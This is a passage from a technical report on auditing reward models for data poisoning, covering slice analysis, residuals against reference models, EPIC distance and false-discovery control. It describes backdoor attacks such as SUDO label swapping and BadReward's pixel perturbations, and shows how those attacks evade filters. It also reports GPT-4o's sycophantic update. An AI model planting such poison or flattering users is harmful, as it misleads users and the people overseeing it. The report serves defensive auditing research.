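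The second measure is not an accuracy, because the longer response is sometimes better and sometimes worse. But the two measures together show how accuracy changed in each case. Ignoring pairs of equal length, any newly correct answer on a pair where the longer response is safer raises both measures. A newly wrong answer on a pair where the shorter response is safer lowers the accuracy and raises the share for longer responses. Therefore, as a percentage of all pairs:

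change where the longer response is safer = (−0.97 + 8.65) / 2 = +3.84

change where the shorter response is safer = (−0.97 − 8.65) / 2 = −4.81

Overall accuracy fell by less than one point because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Assuming the safer response is the longer one in half of the pairs, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 69.1% on those pairs and fell from 78.4% to 68.8% on the others. An auditor who checked the two groups separately would see a clear change in each.

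Wang and colleagues got similar results with other models and data. With a 13-billion-parameter model, safety accuracy fell by 1.2 points and the preference for longer responses rose by 7.7 points. On HH-RLHF data, safety accuracy rose from 60.2% to 60.9%, and the preference for longer responses rose by 10.5 points. In another test, removing the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss before training the reward model restored safety accuracy to 69.93%. The longer response still scored higher in 49.45% of pairs, so an auditor would have been wrong to conclude from safety accuracy alone that the filter had worked.

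One version of the attack swapped labels only on prompts containing "How", so the relevant category is a type of question. The table gives the clean reward model's percentage first and the poisoned model's second.

| Prompts | Safer response scores higher | Longer response scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| With "How" | 71.0 → 60.2 | 32.9 → 64.8 |
| Without "How" | 69.7 → 70.1 | 43.6 → 44.3 |

Safety accuracy fell by almost 11 points on "How" questions and rose slightly on the rest. The clean model's figures imply that between 16% and 19% of the test pairs contained "How", so accuracy over all the pairs fell by only about 1.5 points.

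No major benchmark divides its prompts by their wording in this way, but an auditor can easily do so. The prompts can be sorted by first word, length and whether they ask a question, all without new labels.

### Finer slices

Safety prompts can be split by type of harm and by whether the right response is to refuse. Lambert and colleagues have separate subsets for dangerous requests, offensive requests, and harmless requests that contain alarming words. The harmless requests, which a model should answer, make up 250 of the 740 Safety prompts. In *RM-Bench*, 157 of the 441 Safety prompts are harmless requests like these, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

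Scoring harmful and harmless requests separately matters because a reward model that always scored refusals higher would still get about 64% of the Safety prompts in *RM-Bench* right, with 100% accuracy where refusing is correct and 0% elsewhere. An attack that made a model more likely to reward harmful answers could lower accuracy on the harmful requests while raising it on the harmless ones, and the Safety average would then hide part of the change.

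Breaking results down by type of harm helps detect attacks on a single topic, such as the version of the SUDO attack that covered only prompts about murder, but each type needs a fair number of prompts. If the 450 Safety prompts in RewardBench 2 were divided evenly into ten types of harm, each type would have 45, and a result of 90% would have a margin of error of nearly nine points either way. An auditor who is worried about a particular topic should write about 100 more prompts for it.

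A reward model's accuracy in a language other than English has to be compared with a clean model's accuracy in the same language. LeVine and colleagues' unpoisoned reward model lost 6.6 points of accuracy when they translated the responses, so a similar drop in French is not suspicious in itself. The programming languages in RewardBench are easier to compare, because its six coding subsets have 164 prompts each and all test whether the model can tell correct code from buggy code.

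To break results down by length and formatting, the auditor can copy the design of *RM-Bench*, which separates comparisons in which style favours the good response from those in which it favours the bad one. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong because the thought experiment is about superposition. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. If the auditor compared only the two short answers, the model would pass, and the 0.01 margin would be the only sign of a problem.

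Results for a single entity, such as a company or a politician, need the same separation. If a poisoned model over-rewards praise for an airline, its accuracy rises on pairs where the good response contains the praise and falls on pairs where the bad response does. Mixing the two kinds of pair cancels much of the effect, as it did with length. The more revealing pairs have a bad response that praises the airline and a good response that doesn't mention it. Benchmarks contain hardly any of these for a given company, so the auditor has to create them, for example by inserting praise into answers with a factual error.

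### Finding slices automatically

An auditor can also use software to find candidate slices. The simplest method is to record many properties of each prompt and its responses, such as topic, first word, language, length and the names they mention, then calculate accuracy and average margin for each property and for pairs of properties. This would have found the "How" slice quickly.

Clustering groups similar prompts without needing a list of properties. A program converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and groups neighbouring prompts. The auditor looks for groups in which the suspect model does unusually badly and reads the prompts to see what they have in common.

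The worst cluster always looks bad, however, because the program picked it for its low accuracy. If 1,865 prompts are split into 50 equal clusters, each has about 37. Even if a clean model's true accuracy were 75% in every cluster, chance alone would put the worst one at around 59%. To find out whether a cluster's weakness is real, the auditor describes the cluster in words, writes or collects 100 new prompts that fit the description, and tests the model on those. If the low result was chance, accuracy should return to about 75%, give or take 8.5 points.

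Clustering also tends to group prompts by subject, but an attack may depend on something else. If it targets requests from angry users, for example, those requests could be spread over dozens of clusters, with two or three in each.

### A slice that nobody had built

Results can be good in every existing category while the model has a problem that no category covers. This happened accidentally at OpenAI in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

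According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's evaluations before the launch had generally looked good, but none was designed to track sycophancy. Testers were told to focus on tone and style and were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after users responded well to it in trials. Those trials had the same weakness as the thumbs-up signal, because people who like agreeable answers would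 rate them highly in both.

Testing each change separately wasn't enough either. Willison (2025) highlights a passage in which OpenAI says that the changes had each looked beneficial individually and may have caused the problem in combination. A made-up example shows how this can happen with reward signals. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1.0 lower than a candid one, and the user-feedback signal scores it 0.8 higher. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the flattering answer's total is lower by 0.46:

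0.7 × (−1.0) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.46

If its weight drops to 40%, the flattering answer comes out ahead:

0.4 × (−1.0) + 0.6 × 0.8 = +0.08

Neither signal has changed, so testing each one by category would give the same results as before. The auditor has to test the combined reward, with the weights that the training run will use.

A slice for sycophancy is easy to build. In each prompt, a user states a false belief or proposes a poor plan. The two responses are equally polite and long, but one is candid and the other agrees with the user. With 200 such prompts, the 95% interval is at most seven percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to detect a large shift towards flattery. The testers' vague sense that the model was off would have been a good reason to build this slice before the launch.

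## Comparing scores with a trusted reference model

Slices only help an auditor who has thought of building them. Comparing the suspect model with a reference model depends less on guessing. Once both models' scores for the same responses are on one scale, each response has a residual:

residual = suspect model's score − reference model's score

If the suspect model gives some content a bonus of b_s and the reference gives it a bonus of b_r, the residuals for that content shift by b_s − b_r. With a clean reference, b_r is zero, so the residuals shift by the whole bonus. If the same poison reached both models, the bonuses cancel and the residuals look normal, however carefully they are analyzed.

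### Choosing a reference

An earlier version of the same reward model is the easiest reference to get, because the developer already has it. If it predates the suspect data, the attacker can't have influenced it through that data. A snapshot from the suspect model's own training run is a much weaker choice, because developers normally shuffle the data, which spreads the poisoned pairs throughout the run. Christian, Thompson and colleagues saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps and used 16 pairs per step, so if an attacker had poisoned 0.5% of their pairs, the first snapshot would already have been trained on about 80 poisoned pairs. Early snapshots also differ from finished models for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Between the first snapshot and the last, their Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers".

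An earlier version that passes every test may still be poisoned. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on poisoned examples that taught them to call a tool under the attacker's control. After fine-tuning, the attack worked at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised that to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, because the tool gave correct answers and calling it earned reward. The amplification may not carry over to scalar reward models, which don't go through reinforcement learning as these policies did. But a near-zero attack success rate is still poor evidence that a model learned nothing from poisoned data, so trust in an old checkpoint has to be based on the dates and sources of its data.

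Training a new reference model only on vetted data gives the auditor the most control. The auditor can trust this model because they know who wrote and labelled each pair. Vetted datasets are usually small, so the reference is less accurate and disagrees with the suspect model more often. The auditor can reduce other differences by using the suspect's base model and training settings. If the base models differ, so may the biases that Christian, Thompson and colleagues found reward models inherit from them. An auditor who compared a Gemma-based suspect with a Llama-based reference could easily mistake a cluster of high residuals on love and family for an attacker's work.

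Even versions of one base model can differ in this way. Malik and colleagues built reward models on Tulu 8B at three stages of its post-training. The overall averages were very similar, but the models built on later stages did better in most categories and worse on Safety. If the reference were built on the first stage, a clean model built on the last could look as if someone had weakened its safety preferences. Using exactly the same base avoids this, but both models then inherit any tampering with that base.

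An attacker would have to reach a second organisation, or a source both models share, to poison an independently built public model as well. This kind of reference also produces the most score differences unrelated to poisoning, because the base model, preference data and training settings all differ. Among the ten public models that Christian, Kirk and colleagues studied, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently the models ranked words.

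There are also fewer independent reference models than public reward models, because many share a base model or training data. Five developers built those ten models, all on Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3. Three belong to the GRM family, which was trained partly on public preference data from Skywork, another of the five developers. Only one of the five models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) has a base other than Llama or Mistral. Another of those models, Eurus-RM-7B, was trained on the public collections UltraFeedback and UltraInteract. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) used both collections, along with six others, to train its reward models. Someone who poisoned UltraFeedback could therefore affect reward models in both papers. The auditor should list each candidate's base model and datasets, and reject any candidate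 that shares the suspect's data.

Using several reference models protects against one bad choice of reference. If five models score each response and the auditor takes the median, an attacker must have compromised three of them to control the median. Averaging the scores also reduces noise, but not by much. If each clean model's score has an independent error with variance v, the residual has a variance of 2v against one reference and v(1 + 1/k) against the average of k references. Five references therefore cut the standard deviation of the residuals by 23%, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only 29%, because the suspect model's own error remains.

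In practice, reward models' errors are not independent. Eisenstein and colleagues show a case in which every model in a set gave a good score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Models with different pretraining seeds made more varied errors than models that differed only in fine-tuning, but policies trained against them still learned to exploit weaknesses that all the models shared. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, suggest grouping reward models by similarity and trusting larger groups more, because several methods reached a similar result. This works poorly if a group's models all learned from the same dataset, since one poisoned source could explain their agreement.

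A sensible default is to compare the suspect model with two references, a vetted model built on the same base and a public model with a different base and no shared data. The vetted model keeps harmless differences in scores small, and the public model can expose tampering in the suspect model's base. Content with high residuals against both is worth examining first.

### From scores to residuals

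To put the scores on one scale, the auditor centres them within each prompt and divides them by their overall spread, as described earlier. If both sets of scores now have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the residuals is

1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

The table applies this to a bonus of one standard deviation of the scores. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for a search through 50,000 features, using residuals instead of scores.

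| Correlation between the models | Standard deviation of residuals | Bonus in those units | Responses with the feature for an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 3 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the residuals are as noisy as the suspect model's own scores, so the reference doesn't help this search, and below 0.5 it makes the search worse. At a correlation of 0.8, an audit set of 2,000 responses gives a 50% chance of finding a bonus on 0.5% of them if the feature list includes the target content, whereas the histogram test needed at least 148,000 responses.

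The auditor reads the responses with the largest positive residuals, then those with the largest negative ones. The negative residuals matter because an attack can also lower scores, as Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack did for responses that mentioned a name in the wrong tone.

Slice averages reveal shifts that are too small to notice in any one response. At a correlation of 0.8, the average residual of 400 unrelated responses has a standard error of 0.03, so a shift of 0.1 is about three standard errors from zero. Plotting residuals against a property such as length can also reveal small effects. In the earlier example, where the standardised histogram missed a tilt towards length, the residuals would rise by about 0.2 for each standard deviation of length. With 16,000 responses, that slope is nearly 40 standard errors from zero. Its cause would still need to be found, because two clean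 models can also differ in how much they favour length.

Subtracting the reference score from the suspect model's score produces some large residuals even when the suspect model is clean. At a correlation of 0.8, if the reference scores a response at −3, a clean model's expected score is −2.4, so the expected residual is +0.6. The top of the list therefore fills up with responses that the reference happened to underrate. Subtracting 0.8 times the reference score instead removes this effect.

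Choosing responses by the suspect model's own scores also inflates the residuals. If scores follow a bell curve, the suspect model's top score among 16 responses averages 1.77, and the reference model's score for the same response averages 1.41, which leaves a residual of about 0.35 even without poisoning. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this effect with clean models. When one model picked the best of several responses, models with a different pretraining seed scored that response much lower. Residuals should therefore cover all the responses to each prompt.

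### EPIC distance

It is tempting to reduce the whole comparison to one number. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to measure how far apart two reward functions are without training a policy on either. The calculation starts with canonicalisation, which removes differences that have no effect on the best policy:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

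Here an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′, and γ is the weight on later rewards. E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn at random. For a reward model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. Nothing follows the response, so γ can be set to zero, which leaves

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − E[R(s, A, S′)]

This is the score minus an average score for the same prompt, so centring is a simple case of canonicalisation. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two models' canonicalised scores across the audit set:

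D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the canonicalised scores differ only by a positive scale factor, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if one model exactly reverses the other.

The average in EPIC's formula is over actions drawn independently of the state, which here would mean pairing each prompt with unrelated responses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. An auditor can avoid the problem by averaging over responses written for the prompt, but the resulting measure is only similar to EPIC. Skipping the centring is worse, because a reward model for text can have a different offset for every prompt. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) correlates rewards directly, but its rewards depend only on the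 state the agent ends up in, so canonicalisation would subtract the same constant everywhere and leave the correlation unchanged.

*STARC* (2023) expresses EPIC as half the root-mean-square difference between the canonicalised rewards, after both are scaled to the same overall size. In an audit, this is half the standard deviation of the residuals. EPIC's weakness as an audit tool is that it pools all the responses, so it cannot distinguish a large change to a few scores from a small change to all of them.

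For example, a clean reward model's scores on 10,000 responses might have a correlation of 0.8 with the trusted model's scores. If poisoning adds 3.16 (five standard deviations of the residuals) to the scores of 50 responses, the correlation falls to 0.78 and the EPIC distance rises from 0.316 to 0.331. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 to every score would have the same effect, and retraining a clean model could plausibly change its scores by that much.

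Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much worse a policy can do if it maximises the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to 16K, where K measures how many times more often the resulting policies produce some kind of response than it appears in the audit set. If target content makes up 0.5% of the audit set and the poisoned policy writes nothing else, K is at least 200 and the multiplier is at least 3,200, so even a tiny distance isn't reassuring. If the audit set contains no target content, no finite K exists and the guarantee doesn't apply.

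EPIC is more useful for choosing references. The distances between candidates show which ones are near-copies of each other. If a suspect model is much further from all the candidates than they are from one another, it needs a closer look.

### Large residuals, heavy tails and retraining

The 50 responses that barely moved EPIC are obvious in the tail of the residuals. If clean residuals follow a bell curve, the number above four standard deviations is

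10,000 × P(Z > 4) = 0.3

where Z is a standard bell-curve variable. Raising 50 of the residuals by five standard deviations adds

50 × P(Z > −1) = 50 × 0.84 = 42

The auditor expects to find none and finds about 42, nearly all of which contain the target content.

Real residuals probably have heavier tails, because clean models agree closely about some responses and hardly at all about others. Banerjee and colleagues used ten versions of a reward model to score the preferred responses in four groups of benchmark prompts. The variance of the ten scores for each response ranged from about 3 to 14. The margins varied too, so adding a constant to each version's scores would not have removed the disagreement.

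Banerjee and colleagues trained one full model, froze everything except the final layer, and then trained ten copies of that layer side by side for half a pass over the data. Their description of the ten versions as independently trained therefore overstates the independence. Some of the variation probably comes from the random starting weights of the added copies. Retraining the whole model could produce a different amount of disagreement, but the disagreement would probably still vary between responses.

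That unevenness is enough to make the calculation unreliable. Suppose the residuals have a variance of 3 for 90% of responses and 14 for the other 10%, and are normally distributed within each group. The overall standard deviation is then 2.02. The table shows how many of 10,000 residuals would be above four standard deviations.

| Clean residuals | Above the threshold by chance | Added by raising 50 residuals by 5 standard deviations | Added by raising 50 by 3 |
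|---|---|---|---|
| Single bell curve | 0.3 | 42 | 8 |
| Uneven variances | 15 | 43 | 7 |

An auditor who knows to expect 15 residuals above the threshold from a clean model can still detect the larger bonus. The smaller bonus would be obvious if the residuals followed a single bell curve, but it adds only seven, which is less than two standard deviations above the background of 15. An auditor who assumed a single bell curve would also flag a clean model, because 15 is about 50 times the number that curve predicts.

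Dividing each residual by the spread of several references' scores for the same response makes the comparison worse when there are only a few references, because some spreads come out too small by chance and inflate the residuals. With clean references and normally distributed errors, about 81 of 10,000 clean residuals would exceed four estimated standard deviations with five references, and about three would with 25. Estimating the spread from groups of similar responses solves this with fewer references.

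Retraining also gives each clean model its own scoring quirks. The 25 models in each of Eisenstein and colleagues' sets came from five pretraining seeds, each fine-tuned with five more seeds. In one of their examples, a single model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply that a set of models together scored low. If that model were the suspect, the reply would have a large positive residual even though no one had tampered with the model. Other off-topic replies might have large positive residuals too, and the outliers would then appear to share a theme.

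Disagreement between clean reward models also depends on the text they score. Eisenstein and colleagues had the models rank fresh summaries at intervals during reinforcement learning, and the correlation between the rankings fell as training went on. It fell most when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, and models with different pretraining seeds agreed least. An estimate of normal disagreement from held-out preference pairs will therefore be too low for responses from a heavily trained policy. To know how large residuals can get without poisoning, the auditor needs to measure them between similarly trained clean models, using the same responses as the audit.

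### BadReward with a known and an unknown target

BadReward, the attack on image generators in the 2026 revision of *The Alignment Illusion*, shows how important it is to know the target. The attacker picks a common phrase as a trigger and a visual concept as target content, such as "traffic accident" and blood. The attacker then changes each pixel of a good, bloodless picture of an accident slightly, by at most 8 steps out of 255, until the reward model's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, represents it much like a bloody picture. In the preference data, this altered picture is paired with a visibly worse one. Honest annotators prefer the altered picture, so the reward model learns to reward blood.

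To measure the effect on a finished reward model, the researchers used new prompts containing the trigger and compared images with and without the target content:

gap = average σ(score with target content) − average σ(score without it)

The table gives the gap for two kinds of reward model, with the clean model's figure first. The attacker had poisoned 2% of the pairs.

| Trigger | Target content | CLIP-RM | ImageReward |
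|---|---|---|---|
| traffic accident | blood | −0.163 → 0.523 | −0.121 → 0.379 |
| attractive lady | black skin | −0.066 → 0.622 | −0.031 → 0.468 |
| CEO | baldness | 0.027 → 0.555 | −0.024 → 0.445 |
| fruit | strawberries | 0.034 → 0.601 | 0.005 → 0.640 |
| cat | anime style | −0.011 → 0.277 | −0.038 → 0.205 |
| old | eyeglasses | −0.006 → 0.410 | 0.001 → 0.261 |

Every poisoned figure is at least 0.205 and no clean one is above 0.034, so an auditor who knew the trigger and the target would almost certainly detect the attack, even with very few images. The clean CLIP-RM model preferred the bloody image in 25.8% of pairs, while the poisoned model preferred it in 97.6%. A clean model would prefer the bloody image in all of ten pairs only about once in a million tries.

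Because the formula applies σ to each score, the gap depends on the level of the scores, which is often arbitrary. Raw scores of 1 and −1 give a gap of 0.46, while 6 and 4 give 0.016, although both pairs differ by 2. An auditor who uses this measure should centre the scores first or use the raw difference.

The researchers searched the training data for the poisoned pairs without knowing the target. They used the two detection methods mentioned earlier and a reward model trained on clean pairs. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that the method rates a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

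| Signal from the clean reward model | AUROC | Poisoned pairs caught at a 1% false-positive rate | At a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score for the preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Small margin | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The margin has the better AUROC, but at a 5% false-positive rate, flagging pairs by margin catches fewer poisoned pairs than flagging at random would. Poisoned pairs tend to have lower margins than clean ones, but few of them are among the very lowest. Also looking for unusually high scores didn't help, because few poisoned pairs had them.

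At these rates the better filter would do almost nothing to stop the attack. The clean dataset had 44,900 pairs, so poisoning 2% means adding about 900. The filter would remove about 80 of these along with more than 2,200 clean pairs, lowering the poisoned share only to about 1.9%. The researchers varied the share for the strawberry target in a version of the attack where the attacker chose the labels, and the gap was already at its peak when 1.5% of the pairs were poisoned.

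These two tests use different models and images, as well as assuming different knowledge on the auditor's part. The gap comes from the poisoned model's scores for images that contain the target content, while the filter relies on a clean model's scores for images that only resemble that content according to an encoder. Searching through residuals, which neither test does, could work better than the filter if the audit set includes the right images. Before poisoning, the two image generators put blood in 3% and 5% of their pictures for accident prompts, so 300 such pictures would include roughly ten to fifteen with blood. One of the generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, produced no anime-style cats in 256 attempts, so residuals on its pictures would have missed that target. Reinforcement learning also hardly amplified the style, which appeared in only 2% of the generator's pictures after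 the attack.

Filters for text data have similar problems. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to find poisoned pairs in direct preference optimization data with existing methods that look for unusual internal representations, gradients or losses. These methods missed most of the poisoned pairs. Only a filter for unusually low loss had some success, finding 60% of the pairs in one version of the attack, but it did poorly on two others.

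A reference model trained on data that has only passed filters like these will probably learn much the same preference as the suspect model, so the residuals for the target content will be close to zero. Collecting new labels would correct swapped ones, such as those in the SUDO attack, but not BadReward's, because the annotators' choices were honest. When three people judged each of 120 altered pairs, the majority chose the attacker's preferred image in 110 and flagged one as abnormal. For a reference to be safe against both kinds of attack, the developer has to control where the prompts and responses come from as well as the labels.

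## Setting alarm thresholds and following up an alarm

Each of the four checks will flag something odd in a clean reward model if the auditor runs enough tests. Testing 200 slices of the audit set at the 5% level gives about 10 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 28,500.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the significance level for each slice to 0.05/200, or 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it also misses many real anomalies. Re-examining a suspicious slice takes fairly little work, so the auditor can tolerate a few false alarms as long as most of the flagged slices contain real anomalies.

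### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged slices that are false alarms. With m slices and a target rate q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest p-value the threshold i × q/m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and call it k.
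4. Flag the k slices with the smallest p-values.

The table shows a made-up example with 200 slices and a target rate of 5%. Every p-value after the fifth is above its threshold.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00010 | 0.00025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00040 | 0.00050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00090 | 0.00075 | No |
| 4 | 0.00095 | 0.00100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00400 | 0.00125 | No |

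The third p-value is above its threshold, but the fourth is not, so k is 4 and the procedure flags all four slices. A Bonferroni correction would have flagged only the first.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones, probably including overlapping slices such as "safety prompts" and "long safety prompts". A stricter version, valid for any correlation, divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200, or about 5.9.

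### How many permutations the test needs

A permutation test has to be able to produce p-values as small as these thresholds. If c of B random permutations give a statistic at least as large as the real one, then

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. With B permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.00025 takes at least 3,999 permutations. With 999, the minimum is 0.001, which is the threshold for rank 4. A single poisoned slice could then never raise an alarm by itself, because the procedure would flag nothing unless at least four slices had extreme results.

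Even 3,999 permutations is a bare minimum. A slice with a true p-value of 0.0002 would fail to meet the strictest threshold more than half the time, because a single permutation with a more extreme result than the real one is enough to push its estimated p-value over the threshold. With 99,999 permutations, it would meet the threshold about 84% of the time. The extra permutations take little compute because they reuse the same scores.

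If the test flips the signs of paired differences, the number of prompts in a slice limits how small p can be. Ten prompts give only 1,024 sign patterns, so p cannot fall much below 0.001, however many permutations are run. A one-sided test needs at least 12 prompts to get below 0.00025.

### What Reward Auditor found in 26 models

Zang and colleagues built *Reward Auditor* around a test of this kind. They alter the text of a preference pair in a way that shouldn't change which response is better, then measure how far the reward model's confidence falls:

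d = P(chosen over rejected) before the change − the same probability after it

t = mean(d) / (standard deviation of d / √N)

effect size = mean(d) / standard deviation of d

If the change has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random, recalculates t each time and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original. This avoids assuming that the differences follow a bell curve, which they often didn't.

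A p-value alone is a poor alarm, because a trivial effect becomes statistically significant with enough data. An effect size of 0.05 gives a t-statistic of 0.6 with 129 pairs and 5 with 10,000. Zang and colleagues therefore require both a small p-value and an effect size above a margin that the user chooses.

They also adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to tests that fall into groups. The adapted version multiplies the usual threshold by 1/w, where w is the estimated probability that a given test has no real effect. If half the tests in a group seem to have real effects, w is 0.5 and the group's thresholds double. An auditor could apply this procedure to slices grouped by topic, language or length.

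Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change: five to the prompt, such as adding a random username or typing errors, and five to the responses, such as lengthening or translating them. The table gives effect sizes for four of the models on the chat prompts of *RM-Bench*. An asterisk marks a significant drop.

| Model | Username | Typing errors | Longer responses | Synonyms | Translation |
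|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | −0.16 | 0.07 | 0.77* | 0.27* | 0.46* |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.51* | 0.39* | −0.20 | 0.38* | 0.74* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19* | 0.27* | −0.38 | 0.45* | 0.55* |

Zang and colleagues say that 21 of the 26 models failed, each with its own pattern of weaknesses, but their full results show at least one significant drop for 22 models. Translation lowered confidence significantly in all 22, and 15 of them had drops with both kinds of change. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

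The test is one-sided, so it did not flag the Skywork V2 model's rise in confidence when the responses got longer. An auditor looking for poisoning should test for both rises and falls in confidence, because a planted preference raises confidence whenever the better response contains the target content.

To test whether these weaknesses matter in training, Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They trained two policies with each reward model, one under ordinary conditions and one with altered prompts and response styles, and had GPT-5 compare the answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the lower the win rate of the policy trained under altered conditions tended to be (rank correlation −0.881).

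Ten models is a small sample, and choosing them from two extremes inflates the correlation. If all five high-risk models did worse than all five low-risk ones but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The result is therefore better evidence that the two groups differ than that reward models can be finely ranked.

### Why most alarms are not poisoning

None of the 26 models is known to be poisoned. *Reward Auditor* tests for fragility, and treating its alarms as signs of poisoning would give a false-positive rate of about 85%. If 1 in 100 reward models were poisoned and the test flagged every one of them, a flagged model would have only a 1.2% chance of being poisoned, barely above the 1% chance before the test. If only 5% of clean models set off the alarm, that chance would rise to 17%.

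To set the alarm threshold, the auditor can run the whole audit on clean reward models that differ only through retraining and record the largest anomaly in each. The alarm goes off if the suspect model's largest anomaly exceeds all of these. With K clean models, a clean suspect model sets off the alarm with probability 1/(K + 1), so a 5% false-positive rate requires 19 clean models. With four, the rate is 20%.

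These false alarms will probably resemble the ordinary biases that Fein and colleagues recently measured in five reward models. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models could otherwise judge correctly, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Some newer models preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, the opposite of the usual length bias, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

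Some accidental biases look deliberate, and an auditor who came across them in a suspect model might well assume sabotage. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that when users asked for help with common unethical behaviour, Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to responses that described the mistakes that get people caught. Made-up details, mentioned earlier, raised its scores by 2.52 on average, although a strong language model preferred the responses containing them only 16% of the time.

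Differences between annotators can also produce anomalies. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a language model to write grading instructions that reproduce a reward model's choices. They compared a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users with one trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The instructions for the user-trained model favoured accepting the user's premise and giving concrete output even if it had minor inaccuracies, while those for the expert-trained model penalised invented specifics. If the suspect model was trained on users' preferences and the reference model on experts', flattering answers could have high residuals without any tampering.

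The benchmark can also cause an alarm. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding superficial cues in labelled text, found that apologetic refusals in the Safety category of RewardBench 2 had 161 times the odds of being the preferred response. A reward model that scored apologies lower could therefore lose accuracy in that category without becoming more tolerant of harm.

### Repeating the test and tracing the cause

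The auditor should first repeat the test on fresh prompts and responses, as with the worst cluster in a search for slices. If four slices were flagged, the Bonferroni correction in this second round covers only those four, so each slice needs a p-value below 0.0125. About 140 fresh prompts per slice then give a 90% chance of confirming an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

It helps to score the same fresh text with outside models. When Hahm and colleagues gave four outside reward models their matched answers with and without "AI", those models more often preferred the answers without it, so better writing in the answers that mentioned "AI" is unlikely to explain their own model's preference.

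If the anomaly persists, the auditor next searches the training pairs. Suppose the suspect model over-rewards praise for an airline. The auditor finds every pair in which only one response praises the airline, then calculates how often that response was preferred in each supplier's data. A rate of 95% from one supplier and 50% from the others would be a strong lead.

When the anomaly has no obvious keyword, influence functions can suggest which pairs to read. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that the direct method, retraining without one example at a time, usually takes too much computation. Influence functions instead estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more:

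influence of pair z on A ≈ −∇A · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(z)

Here A measures the anomaly, for example as the average extra score for praising the airline. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large positive value means the pair probably strengthened the anomaly.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested this on reward models. The researchers flipped labels in sets of 15,000 preference pairs to introduce a bias towards length or sycophancy, then used influence scores to find the flipped pairs. The scores beat every baseline for both biases. The method required a carefully designed set of unbiased validation pairs, which an auditor can only build after learning what the anomaly is.

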